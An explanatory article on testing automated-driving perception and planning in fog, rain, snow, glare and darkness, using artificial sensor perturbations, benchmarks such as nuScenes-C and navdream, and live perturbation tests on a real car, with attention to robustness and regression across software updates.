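# Testing automated driving in varied weather, light and traffic, and checking that software updates do not make it worse

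## What is tested, and how

Automated driving is the use of software to steer, brake and accelerate a road vehicle based on data from cameras and other sensors. Companies offer forms ranging from systems that hold a car in its lane while a human watches to taxis with nobody at the wheel. Two safety questions come up repeatedly. The first is whether software that drives well on a dry, bright road also drives well in fog, low sun, darkness or heavy traffic. The second is whether a new version of the software is worse at something the previous one did well, which can happen even if it is better overall. Manufacturers release new versions often, usually over a wireless connection (an over-the-air update).

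### From sensor data to a driving action

In a modular system, separate programs do separate parts of the work. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes the early steps, which begin with the sensors. A camera delivers images. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. A radar uses radio waves in a similar way to measure distance and speed. A data-processing stage then filters the sensor data, aligns it in time and space and, in many designs, merges it. Perception uses the result to identify objects on the road, locate them and predict where they will go. Planning uses this information to choose a path and a speed, and a control program converts the choice into steering angle and brake pressure. The cycle repeats many times a second.

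Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van at dusk. If perception outputs "pedestrian, 25 metres ahead, moving left", planning sets a lower speed and control applies the brakes. If perception misses the pedestrian in the dim light, planning can work as designed and still keep the car at full speed.

An end-to-end model replaces most of this chain with a single trained network that maps sensor data to a path or to steering commands. Engineers train it on large amounts of recorded driving instead of writing rules for things such as pedestrians. Unless the designers add extra outputs, testers also have no intermediate result that shows whether the network detected a pedestrian. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, asked practitioners at one long-established car company which testing problems mattered most. Two questions tied for first, each scoring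 4.40 out of 5: how the choice between modular and end-to-end design changes testing, and how to argue that the tests of an end-to-end system are complete. Only five people rated the questions, so the scores are a rough guide. The literature search that followed may be more informative, as it found sixteen relevant papers on the first question and one on the second.

### What weather and light do to the sensors

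A camera depends on light from the sun, street lamps or headlights, while lidar and radar emit their own signals. That difference, together with wavelength, explains most of the ways the three sensors fail.

The water droplets in fog, typically around a hundredth of a millimetre across, scatter visible light. Some of the light from a distant car therefore never reaches the lens, while scattered daylight adds a grey haze to the picture. As a result, contrast falls exponentially with distance. An object at distance *d* keeps a fraction e^(−βd) of its contrast, where β measures the density of the fog. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so β is roughly 3 divided by the visibility. With 100 metres of visibility, a car 50 metres ahead keeps about 22% of its contrast.

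Lidar pulses are near-infrared light, which fog scatters about as strongly as visible light, and they cross the fog twice. The echo from the same car therefore returns with e^(−2βd), or about 5%, of its strength in clear air, which shortens the lidar's range. Droplets close to the sensor also send light back, and the lidar can register them as points on objects that do not exist.

Car radar uses a wavelength of about four millimetres, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, so its signal passes through fog with little loss. In any weather, it measures distance and speed well but direction coarsely, and it cannot detect the text on a sign or a painted lane line. It also has trouble telling a stopped car from a bridge or a drain cover, which return strong echoes too. A car that relies on radar in fog may therefore detect an object ahead but have little evidence of what it is.

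Raindrops are larger and much further apart than fog droplets, so light gets between them. The worst interference often comes from drops on the lens or windscreen, which distort the image, and from spray behind lorries, which acts like a patch of fog. Wet asphalt acts partly like a mirror, reflecting some lidar pulses away from the sensor, so the point cloud has fewer points on the road surface. Reflected headlights also hide lane markings from the camera. Heavy rain weakens radar signals somewhat because the drops are close in size to the radar's wavelength. Snowflakes produce false lidar echoes, settled snow hides lane markings, and a crust of ice or wet snow can block the camera, lidar or radar.

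Glare and darkness mainly affect cameras. Low sun turns part of the image pure white, hiding whatever was there. In darkness, the camera must either expose for longer, which blurs anything that moves, or amplify a weak signal, which adds noise. Lidar works well at night, though direct sun raises the background noise in its detector. Neither glare nor darkness affects radar much.

Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023) studied all three sensors together in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*. They recorded a test vehicle as the target, by day and by night, in a controlled environment where they could set and repeat the rain and fog. From the recordings they developed a method of degradation detection, software that estimates which part of the sensor data has become unreliable and how badly. Testing sensors together matters because carmakers combine them in the hope that one will still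 work when another doesn't. Real fog weakens camera and lidar at the same time, so a test that adds fog to the camera images but not to the lidar data does not reproduce real conditions.

### Operating limits, and who responds at them

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers designed it for. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) includes limits of environment, geography and time of day, as well as the presence or absence of certain traffic. Under draft United Nations rules, a manufacturer would have to describe the area, the types of road and their speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) by the law firm Sidley. The domain affects how to interpret a poor result in dense fog. If the domain excludes dense fog, the test should establish whether the car recognises the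 fog and responds sensibly.

What counts as sensible depends on the level of automation. The usual scale, from the engineering standards body SAE International, runs from 0 (no automation) to 5. Its current version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), classes Levels 1 and 2 as driver assistance. Level 1 supports the driver with steering or speed, Level 2 supports the driver with both, and a human must supervise continually. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is driver assistance despite its name. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADS), which do the whole driving task without a human supervising. At Level 3, a human must still take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. A Level 4 system can keep the risk down without a human but works only under defined conditions, as Waymo's driverless taxis do. Level 5 would cover every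 condition in which people can drive.

If a Level 2 car enters a fog bank that its system cannot cope with, the driver has to notice and act, possibly with no warning. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the United States road safety regulator, states the rule for Levels 0 to 2 as "You drive, you monitor." A legal text on driver assistance in EUR-Lex, the European Union's database of law, warns that such a system may fail to recognise some environmental conditions and that the driver always remains responsible. In SAE's scheme, even a driver who has stopped watching the road still has the role of driver.

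SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an earlier edition, gives the detailed rules for the higher levels. A Level 3 system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the human takes over. A Level 4 system must reach a "minimal risk condition" on its own. This is a stable stop, for example on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on, and the ADS may operate briefly outside its design domain to reach it. A driverless car that meets unexpected fog therefore has to drive some distance in fog to stop safely, so its makers have reason to test it beyond the conditions they advertise.

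### From recorded drives to public roads

The cheapest tests use recorded data. Engineers feed stored sensor data to the software and compare its output with hand-made labels or with the path the human driver took. They can give two versions of the software exactly the same input over thousands of drives. They can also add perturbations (called corruptions in many benchmarks), which are artificial changes that imitate weather, poor light or a sensor fault at graded strengths, known as severity levels. They cannot observe the consequences of an error, because the recording continues along the human's path whatever the software outputs. This is called an open-loop test. Suppose a model steers one degree off line at 72 km/h. On the road, the car would be a metre out of position after three seconds and its cameras would show an unfamiliar view, but the recording still shows the view from the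 middle of the lane.

Simulation allows closed-loop testing, in which the software drives a virtual car and its actions determine what the virtual sensors deliver next. Small errors can grow into a collision without anyone being hurt, and engineers can repeat a near miss ten thousand times at slightly different speeds. However, the virtual world may not resemble the real one. Rendered fog may leave out the false lidar echoes that real fog produces, and simulated drivers may brake more considerately than real ones. The practitioners consulted by Song and colleagues rated the question of simulation's credibility 4.20 out of 5, close behind the two questions about end-to-end models.

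Both kinds of test usually run on large computers in a data centre. The car's own computer is smaller, and engineers often compress a network to fit it, which can change the network's output. Replaying recorded data on the car's computer reveals these changes and any delays. At 72 km/h, the car travels two metres during each extra tenth of a second of delay. The program may run more slowly on a crowded street, where it has many objects to track, than on an empty one. The replay is still open-loop, so it doesn't show where the car would have ended up.

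A less common method alters the live sensor data in a moving car, using a program placed between the sensors and the driving software. A safety driver is ready to take over. The steering, tyres and delays are real, the loop is closed, and the engineers choose the severity of the perturbation. But the road stays dry and the tyres keep their full grip, no water collects on the lens, and other drivers behave as they would on a clear day.

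A test track can supply real water, real darkness and a dummy pedestrian that crosses at the same moment in every run. But it allows only a small number of runs. A car that stops for the dummy in ten runs out of ten could still have a true failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Tracks also offer few situations, and a manufacturer that knows them in advance can tune its software to them.

Testing on public roads exposes the vehicle to real conditions, but testers control almost none of them. They can't schedule fog or have the same cyclist swerve again for the next software version. Serious failures are also rare, so measuring how often they happen takes enormous distances. If a fleet drives 1,000 kilometres in fog without a crash, the result shows with 95% confidence only that its crash rate in fog is below about three per 1,000 kilometres. The tests also expose other road users to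 risk.

According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules for automated driving systems (ADS) that a UN forum approved in June 2026 call for simulation, track testing and real-world trials, and set criteria for judging whether the virtual tools are credible. Member countries can object to one of the legal texts, a draft regulation on approving vehicles with ADS, until the end of January 2027, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

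### Robustness and regression

Robustness is how much of its performance a system keeps when conditions move away from those in which it does best. Engineers test it by running the same software in different conditions, and a simple measure is the pass rate in fog divided by the pass rate in clear weather. A regression is something that an earlier version of the software did correctly and a later one does not. Engineers look for regressions by running both versions in the same conditions.

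The invented figures below show why a single average is not enough to answer either question. Each version goes through 900 tests in clear weather and 100 in fog.

| | Clear weather | Fog | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 810 of 900 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 890 of 1,000 (89%) |
| New version | 855 of 900 (95%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 925 of 1,000 (92.5%) |

The new version's pass rate is 3.5 points higher overall but ten points lower in fog, and its robustness by the simple measure drops from 0.89 to 0.74. The overall gain depends on the mix of tests. At these pass rates, the old version would do better overall if more than a third of the tests were in fog. A company that tests mostly in a sunny city could release the new version honestly believing it to be an improvement.

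Robustness can also fall without any regression. If the new version had passed the same 80 foggy tests as before, its ratio would still have dropped to 0.84 because it improved in clear weather. The totals don't show which individual results changed. The ten-point loss could come from ten new failures, or from twenty-five new failures and fifteen new successes, so some methods count negative flips, which are tests that the old version passed and the new one fails.

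Two equally good versions can also score differently by chance. If each were tested on a separate random sample of a hundred foggy situations, their scores would differ by ten points or more about one time in ten. Running both versions on identical recordings removes much of that noise, but track and road tests never repeat exactly and need many more runs for the same certainty. Every update also adds a row to the table that somebody has to fill in. Another problem practitioners raised with Song and colleagues was how to reuse safety evidence from one update to the next, which scored 3.80 out of 5.

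## Artificial weather and darkness added to recorded drives

Bad weather is rare and expensive to record, so researchers often alter the sensor data from drives recorded in good weather. The labels stay valid, because adding fog to an image does not change the position of a pedestrian 25 metres ahead. The clear and foggy frames show the same street and traffic at the same moment, so any difference in the software's output must come from the artificial fog.

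The recordings often come from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 drives of about twenty seconds each. The recording car carried a lidar and six cameras with a combined 360-degree view, and annotators drew a labelled three-dimensional box around each object in one frame every half second. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) created nuScenes-C by applying 27 kinds of perturbation, each at five severity levels, to about 6,000 of these frames. Four kinds imitate weather (snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight), and the rest imitate sensor faults, the effects of motion, oddly shaped or partly hidden objects, and misalignment between the cameras and lidar.

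Darkness is not among the 27, although three kinds of image noise imitate the grain that a camera produces in low light. A different benchmark, RoboBEV, does include darkness, and its data have the same name. In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) altered the camera images of the same frames in eight ways, at three levels each, and tested 33 perception systems on them.

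### Making a foggy, snowy or dark frame

Fog is added to the point cloud and the camera images separately. For the lidar, nuScenes-C uses a physical model from *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021). The model weakens each echo according to the object's distance and the density of the fog. Where droplets close to the sensor would send back more light than the weakened echo, the model replaces the true point with a false one closer to the sensor. The five fog levels set the density β between 0.005 and 0.06 per metre, giving visibility from 600 metres down to 50. At the highest level, a car 50 metres ahead returns 0.25% of the echo it would return in clear air.

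The method for adding fog to the camera images is cruder. An image-editing library draws fog at one of five preset strengths, and a grey layer whose opacity rises from 10% to 50% then covers the whole picture. The layer is equally opaque at every distance, so at 50% opacity it halves the contrast of a car ten metres away and of a car a hundred metres away. Real fog with 50 metres of visibility would leave the nearer car 55% of its contrast and the farther one 0.25%. The presets also have no stated visibility, so the camera and lidar data may represent different fog densities at the same severity level.

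Snow is added in the same way. A physical model alters the lidar data at increasing snowfall rates, while the camera images are overlaid with drawn flakes and a grey layer and darkened by 30%. Some lidar models simulate wet ground as well as falling flakes, including the one in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022).

Darkness is the simplest condition to add. RoboBEV reduces the brightness of each image to 50, 40 or 30 percent of the original. The result is a dim picture of a street in daylight, without the headlights, lit shop windows and black gaps between street lamps that make up much of what a camera has to handle at night.

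In both benchmarks, the researchers also chose severity levels that would make a useful test. Xie and colleagues wanted perturbations that lower performance without entirely destroying it, and the levels in nuScenes-C generally leave objects visible to a human eye. The highest level therefore does not represent the worst weather a car might meet, and level 3 snow and level 3 fog are not matched on any measure of hazard.

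### From boxes to a robustness figure

Perception software outputs boxes, each with a category and a confidence. In nuScenes, a box counts as correct if its centre is close enough, measured along the ground, to the centre of a labelled object of the same category. Average precision combines the share of objects the software found with the share of its boxes that were correct.

Suppose there are four cars on the road and the software outputs four boxes. From most to least confident, the boxes are right, right, wrong and right, so one car is missed. At each correct box, the scorer calculates the share of boxes so far that were right, which gives 1, 1 and 3/4. The missed car counts as 0. The average precision is the mean over the four cars, 0.69. Suppose that in fog the software outputs only three boxes, which are right, wrong and right. The shares are 1 and 2/3, the two missed cars count as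 0, and average precision drops to 0.42. The official calculation adds some refinements, then averages over ten categories of object and several matching distances to give the mean average precision, or mAP, usually reported out of 100.

The nuScenes detection score, or NDS, gives half its weight to mAP. The other half depends on how accurate the correct boxes are in position, size, heading, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked:

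NDS = (5 × mAP + sum of the five accuracy scores) / 10

Here mAP and each accuracy score range from 0 to 1. An accuracy score is 1 minus the error, or 0 if the error exceeds 1.

Dong and colleagues turn either score into a robustness figure by dividing the loss by the original score. They call it the relative corruption error:

relative error = (score on clear frames − score on perturbed frames) / score on clear frames

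BEVFusion, a system that combines cameras and lidar, had an mAP of 68.45 on the original frames and 54.10 in artificial fog, averaged over the five levels. The loss of 14.35 points is a relative error of 21% (14.35 / 68.45). In the same fog, its NDS fell from 71.40 to 62.73, a relative error of only 12%. The accuracy half of the NDS covers only objects that the software found, so missing a car in the fog does not directly lower that half. Robustness figures from two publications are therefore comparable only if both use the same score.

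Relative losses can also make a weak system look better than it is. In artificial snow, PointPillars, an early lidar system, lost less than 1% of its mAP, while BEVFusion lost 8%. But PointPillars scored only 27.69 without the snow, and BEVFusion still scored more than twice as high in the snow. Across their 33 systems, Xie and colleagues found that those with better ordinary scores also scored better under perturbation, but did not necessarily keep a larger share of their performance.

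### Detection results from 2023 and 2026

The table compares three systems that Dong and colleagues tested in 2023 with RoboDistill, which Song, Liu and colleagues presented in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026). The figures are mAP on nuScenes-C, averaged over the five severity levels.

| System and sensors | Original | Snow | Rain | Fog | Sunlight |
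|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer, cameras (2023) | 41.7 | 5.7 | 25.0 | 32.8 | 41.7 |
| CenterPoint, lidar (2023) | 59.3 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 43.8 | 54.2 |
| BEVFusion, both (2023) | 68.5 | 62.8 | 66.1 | 54.1 | 64.4 |
| RoboDistill, cameras (2026) | 53.3 | 51.0 | 50.9 | 51.1 | 52.2 |
| RoboDistill, lidar (2026) | 65.1 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 65.0 |
| RoboDistill, both (2026) | 70.5 | 69.0 | 68.8 | 68.0 | 68.6 |

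In 2023, the combined system scored highest in every column. The camera system lost 86% of its mAP in snow and 40% in rain. In fog, the lidar system lost 26% and the camera system 21%, which is consistent with the physics of the two sensors.

In the sunlight column, the camera-based BEVFormer lost nothing while the lidar-based CenterPoint lost 9%, even though low sun is mainly a problem for cameras. The likely reason is that the program paints a sun only 30 to 70 pixels in size into an image 1,600 pixels wide, and real glare can cover far more. The result is therefore not evidence that a camera system can cope with driving into a sunset.

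Combining sensors did not always help. Dong and colleagues applied most of the same perturbations to KITTI, an older collection of recorded drives. In fog, the average precision of PV-RCNN, a lidar system, in detecting cars fell from 84 to 79. That of Focals Conv, which also uses cameras, fell from 86 to 45. Dong and colleagues explain that good images help a combined system when only the lidar data are bad, but when the weather degrades both, the system takes in errors from both.

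The KITTI systems also did much worse in bad weather than the nuScenes systems. Snow and rain each reduced the average precision of every KITTI system by more than 35%. KITTI was recorded mostly in clear weather, while the nuScenes drives include rain, and Dong and colleagues think this is why systems trained on nuScenes were more robust. If so, a robustness score depends as much on the training data as on the system's design.

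Errors in correcting for the car's motion did more harm than weather in the 2023 tests. A lidar takes a fraction of a second to complete a sweep, and the car moves during that time, so software shifts the points to where they would have been at a single moment. Small errors in this correction lowered CenterPoint's score from 59.3 to 11.0.

By 2026, RoboDistill with both sensors lost only 2% to 4% in each kind of weather, and its camera version scored 51.0 in snow, compared with 5.7 for BEVFormer. The system starts from the Segment Anything Model, a large image network trained on more than 11 million pictures. Song, Liu and colleagues trained that network further to reconstruct clean driving images from copies with the perturbations applied and parts hidden.

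That last step makes the results hard to interpret, because the perturbations used in training were the same types, at the same five levels, as those in the test. A network that has learned to remove the snowflakes drawn by one software library may be no better at handling real snow. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), an earlier benchmark for camera images, explicitly rules out training on the test perturbations, because they are meant to measure how a model copes with something it has not met before.

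Song, Liu and colleagues also ran their system without the extra training. In artificial rain on KITTI, average precision was 56.8 without the extra training and 86.8 with it. In artificial sunlight on nuScenes, the figures were 57.9 and 68.6. Some of the gain must come from seeing any driving images at all, and the comparison does not separate this from the effect of training on the same perturbations used in the test. A fair test would leave a few kinds of weather out of the training and report the results for those separately.

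The largest version of RoboDistill processes three frames a second on a data-centre chip, so a car at 72 km/h travels almost seven metres between frames. The smallest version scores nearly the same and runs at 5.8 frames a second, which is still slow for a car's own computer.

### Planned paths in darkness, snow and fog

How much a lower detection score matters to the driving depends on which objects the system misses. Missing a car directly ahead could be fatal, but missing one parked on the far side of the road may not affect the driving at all. Some benchmarks therefore score the planned path instead, although these tests are still open-loop, meaning that the plan has no effect on what happens next in the recording.

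Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) built such a test from nuScenes in *RoboDriveVLM*. It covers darkness, excess brightness, fog, snow, rain and motion blur at three levels each, with 5,689 frames for each kind. Their system, also called RoboDriveVLM, is a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text. Here it receives camera images and lidar and radar data drawn as pictures from above, and it answers with a list of positions for the car over the next three seconds. The path error is the distance between the planned position and the human driver's actual position, averaged over the points one, two and three seconds ahead.

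The table gives the path error in metres at each level of darkness. Liao and colleagues rebuilt DriveVLM and OpenEMMA, two other vision-language systems, from their published descriptions and trained them on the same base model.

| System | Original | Low | Middle | High | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDriveVLM, all sensors | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
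| DriveVLM | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

With all its sensors, RoboDriveVLM plans almost as well at the middle level of darkness as in daylight. At the highest level, its error more than doubles, and the share of planned paths that run into something rises from 0.14% to 0.46%. The average error across the three tests, 0.57 metres, matches none of them. Someone who saw only that figure would expect the system to get moderately worse in the dark and would have no reason to look for a threshold beyond which it fails.

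Engineers setting the limits of an operational design domain need to know where that threshold is. The three levels correspond to settings of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 in an image-editing program, so the threshold lies somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8. Finding it would require testing more levels in that range and relating the settings to the light on an actual road.

The average also hides how the benefit of the extra sensors varied by level. At the two lower levels, adding lidar and radar cut the error by 0.12 and 0.16 metres. At the highest level, the version with cameras alone did slightly better, even though Liao and colleagues had left the lidar data unchanged and the system with lidar still had a good point cloud of the road ahead.

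They also tried a version that adapts to the conditions using 32 samples of the test data before scoring begins. Its mean errors at the three levels of darkness were 0.41, 0.42 and 0.88 metres, which average 0.57, the same as without the adaptation. Their summary instead gives a mean error in darkness of 0.50 metres, which would be a clear improvement.

OpenEMMA's error is the same at every level of darkness, but it was high to begin with. The system plans from one front image and five seconds of the car's own past speed and steering. It may mostly be continuing the earlier motion, in which case the constant error would reflect how little it uses the camera rather than an ability to handle darkness.

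Path error and collision rate can also rise by very different amounts. UniAD, an end-to-end model that uses only cameras, had a path error of 0.66 metres on the original frames and 0.81 in fog, an increase of less than a quarter. The share of its planned paths that ran into a recorded object rose from 0.13% on the original frames to 0.56% in fog, 0.59% in rain and 0.69% in snow. For RoboDriveVLM, the share rose only from 0.14% to between 0.17% and 0.18% in the three kinds of weather. These percentages represent few events, since 0.14% of 5,689 frames is about eight. The rise for UniAD is probably real, but the rise for RoboDriveVLM amounts to two or three frames at each severity level and could easily be chance, especially since neighbouring frames come from the same drive.

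All these path errors are measured against the path a human drove on the original day, which the test treats as correct. If the human drove at 50 km/h and the software chose 40 km/h because of the fog, it would be 8.3 metres behind the human's position after three seconds. The test would record an error several times larger than any in the table, even though slowing down may have been the right decision.

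### Restyling a scene without changing the road

A planner may do badly on recordings of rainy drives because the roads were harder, not because of the rain. *The Constant Eye* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark called navdream, designed to separate the two effects. It uses 2,304 scenes from NAVSIM, a collection of real drives that leaves out trivial situations such as standing still. An image generator called Flux repainted each scene in ten styles using written prompts, for example to add dense snowflakes, reduce the visibility and cover the ground with snow. The road, the vehicles and the correct path are meant to stay the same, so if the planned path changes, the cause should be the appearance of the scene.

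The score runs from 0 to 100. It is a weighted average of progress, lane keeping, comfort and the time left before a possible collision, multiplied by four factors for serious faults: causing a collision, leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction and running a red light. A zero on any of these four factors makes the whole score zero.

Wang and colleagues tested three end-to-end planners that use only cameras. LTF calculates a single path directly, DiffusionDrive refines rough paths in several steps, and GTRS-Dense rates a large fixed list of candidate paths and picks the best. They ran each planner in its original form, with extra training on five of the ten styles, and with a new vision component called DINOv3. DINOv3 is a large general-purpose image network, which they kept unchanged while training the planner on top of it. They tested every version only on the other five styles.

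| Planner | Score, original images | Score, restyled images | Loss | Loss after training on other styles | Loss with frozen DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 | 76.0 | 10.1% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 | 80.4 | 7.9% | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 | 82.9 | 5.8% | 3.1% | 0.7% |

The frozen network removed about nine tenths of the loss for all three planners, while extra training on other styles removed between a third and two thirds.

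The planner's score fell less on the altered images when the vision network was frozen. In a separate comparison using a smaller version of DINOv3, the score fell by 2.2% with the network frozen and by 7.5% when the researchers trained the network along with the planner. Both versions scored the same on the original images, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that training lets the network specialise in textures peculiar to its training images, and that weather changes those textures. A software update that retrains the vision component to gain a fraction of a point on ordinary roads could therefore lose several points in snow.

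The planners also failed in different ways. LTF mostly got worse at staying on the road, where its score fell from 92.4 to 87.5. GTRS-Dense mostly made less progress (81.8 to 75.9), and in one example it planned hardly any movement. Some of the drop in progress may not be a fault, because the score rewards progress as much in a snowstorm as on a dry day and would also penalize a planner that slowed down sensibly.

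Repainting may not fully separate appearance from geometry. A generator that repaints a whole picture could erase a distant cyclist or change the colour of a traffic light, and the path would then change for a reason other than appearance. The DINOv3 results are somewhat reassuring, because those planners worked from the same repainted pictures and lost 1% or less, so most of what a planner needs must have survived.

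However, each loss in the table is an average over five styles, so it does not measure the effect of weather alone. The ten styles are heavy rain, heavy snow, light dust, dawn, dusk, dappled light, a vintage photograph, toy-like computer graphics, motion blur and digital noise. They do not include fog or night. DINOv3 was also trained on an enormous range of pictures, probably including many of snow and many old photographs, so a style that was new to the planner may not have been new to the network. Like the tests by Liao and colleagues, navdream is open-loop, which is a serious limitation because scores on recorded data have turned out to predict real driving poorly.

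### Does artificial weather predict results in real weather?

Dong and colleagues made the most direct check by scoring the same ten systems on real rain and on artificial rain. They could do this because the nuScenes drives are labelled for sun, rain, day and night. The table gives mAP for three of the systems.

| System and sensors | Real sun | Real rain | Artificial rain | Real day | Real night |
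|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer, cameras | 41.0 | 44.0 | 25.0 | 41.9 | 21.2 |
| CenterPoint, lidar | 56.0 | 54.2 | 56.1 | 56.7 | 31.0 |
| BEVFusion, both | 67.2 | 68.7 | 66.1 | 67.5 | 39.5 |

Artificial rain affects the scores of the lidar system and the combined system about as much as real rain does. It is far less accurate for cameras. BEVFormer scored slightly higher in real rain than in sunshine, but artificial rain reduced its mAP by 40%. Dong and colleagues acknowledge the gap and attribute it to the difficulty of producing realistic images, but they argue that the benchmark is still valid because the systems keep their relative order.

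The ranking in artificial rain does not fully match the ranking in real rain. The lidar system PointPillars beats BEVFormer in artificial rain with a score of 27.7, but in real rain it scores 27.1 and loses to BEVFormer by 17 points. Scores on the unaltered frames put the ten systems in the same order as scores in real rain. Some of that agreement is expected, because the unaltered frames include the rainy drives. Still, the artificial rain added nothing useful for choosing between these ten systems in this kind of rain, and it introduced an error.

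Comparing real recordings does not isolate the effect of weather or darkness either. In the night columns, BEVFormer, which uses cameras, lost 49% of its mAP, and CenterPoint, which uses only lidar, lost 45%. Lidar does not need daylight, so something other than darkness must have made the night drives harder, perhaps the roads or the mix of objects on them. The rainy drives may likewise have been easier for reasons unrelated to rain, which would explain why a camera system did better on them.

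Fog is harder to check, because nuScenes has no label for it. Seeing Through Fog, Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions and Ithaca365 include recordings made in real bad weather. Dong and colleagues object that these collections cover few situations and come from other cities, cars and sensors, so a drop in the score might not be due to the weather. *MultiCorrupt* (2024), another benchmark that adds artificial weather to nuScenes, makes the same argument. The objection is reasonable, but it means that these benchmarks leave out the comparison with real fog that would show whether their artificial fog is realistic.

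Work on lidar offers more support. Hahner and colleagues trained detectors on their artificial fog, tested them on the Seeing Through Fog dataset, and found that the training helped in real fog. Xie and colleagues point to a similar link for image classifiers, where robustness to artificial perturbations goes together with better results on real changes. Both findings are about improvement, though, and training in artificial fog can make a detector better in real fog even if its score in artificial fog is a poor predictor of its score in real fog.

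A proper test of artificial fog would need recordings of the same car on the same road, once in clear air and once in real fog of known density, with the same objects in the same places. Researchers could add artificial fog of that density to the clear recording and compare the system's scores in real and artificial fog. The controlled rain and fog that Sezgin and colleagues used for their sensor recordings would suit this well. Without such a comparison, a good score in artificial fog shows only that a system can handle one program's version of fog. A sudden failure like RoboDriveVLM's in the dark is more useful because it gives engineers a specific condition to test on a real road.

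## Injecting weather effects into a real car's sensors

A recording cannot show whether an error caused by fog or glare would have made the car hit a parked van. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) altered the live sensor data of a full-size car while the software was driving it. They also applied the same perturbations to recorded data to compare each score on the recording with what happened on the street.

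### The car, the street and the software

The car is a Volkswagen Passat plug-in hybrid with five cameras, three lidars on a roof rack and satellite positioning accurate to about two centimetres. It drove on a 450-metre public street with a 30 km/h limit, three curves and no junctions or pedestrian crossings. The street has no lane markings, and parked cars take up part of the right-hand lane, so the software has to find the free part of the road. In the live perturbation tests the car drove at a fixed 20 km/h.

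The researchers tested two driving systems. The camera system is a small end-to-end model based on DAVE-2, a network design from 2016. Its eight main layers turn one camera image into a steering command. It was trained on 292,000 images from 150 drives on the same street. The lidar system, Autoware Mini, is modular. It removes ground points, groups the rest into clusters, draws a box around each cluster and uses a stored map to plan a path around the boxes.

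The paper calls both of them autonomous driving systems, but the camera network only steers, at a speed the researchers chose. In SAE's scheme, that is closer to driver assistance.

### 72 perturbations in three settings

The 41 camera perturbations come from PerturbationDrive, an open software library. Twelve imitate weather and light, such as frost, smoke, sun glare and raindrops on the lens. The others add noise, blur, distortion, drawn patterns or false colours. To set the severity levels for most effects, three people separately increased the strength until they could no longer tell from the picture what a driver should do (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026, *PerturbationDrive*). The highest level lies just below that point, and the range below it is divided into five equal steps. Level 5 frost is therefore frost that a person can only just see through, and it does not correspond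 to any measured amount of ice.

Most of the 31 lidar perturbations come from nuScenes-C and MultiCorrupt, and each has three levels. Testing every perturbation at every level takes 41 × 5 + 31 × 3 = 298 runs.

The researchers did 298 runs on a 128-second recording of a drive in cloudy weather. They did another 298 by replaying recorded data on the car's own computer, to measure how long each perturbation took. A camera perturbation had to finish within 33 milliseconds and a lidar perturbation within 200, or the driving software would have received its data late. Five camera and eleven lidar perturbations were too slow. The five camera perturbations included fog and rain, so the live camera results don't cover either.

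The researchers tested the remaining perturbations in 119 live drives. For each perturbation, they began at the strongest level and tried a weaker level only after a failure. This saved time on the road but left most combinations of perturbation and level with one drive or none. A further 30 drives tested a retrained version of the camera network.

### Lidar fog that runs in real time

The detailed lidar models were the slowest. MultiCorrupt's snow model took an average of 36 seconds per lidar sweep, so Lambertenghi and colleagues wrote simpler snow, rain and fog models that treat each point separately.

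Suppose that each metre of fog removes the same small fraction of the laser points that would otherwise have come back. If α is the rate of loss per metre, the number of surviving points falls in proportion to itself as distance grows, which gives an exponential curve. The probability that a point at distance *d* survives is

P(d) = e^(−αd)

With α = 0.02 per metre, about 90% of points remain at 5 metres, 37% at 50 metres (e^−1) and 14% at 100 metres (e^−2). The program randomly deletes points to match these percentages. A parked car 50 metres away that normally returns 40 points would be left with about 15, and probably a different 15 in the next sweep. The rate α corresponds to 2β in the formula for echo strength in fog, so α = 0.02 represents visibility of roughly 300 metres.

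Real fog removes lidar points less randomly than the program does, because the lidar loses only the echoes that become too weak to detect. A dark bumper would disappear before a reflective number plate, whereas the program thins out both equally.

The program also adds false points close to the car, like those real droplets produce. If a system detects obstacles by clustering points, enough false points close together can form a cluster, and the planner then has to steer around an obstacle that does not exist.

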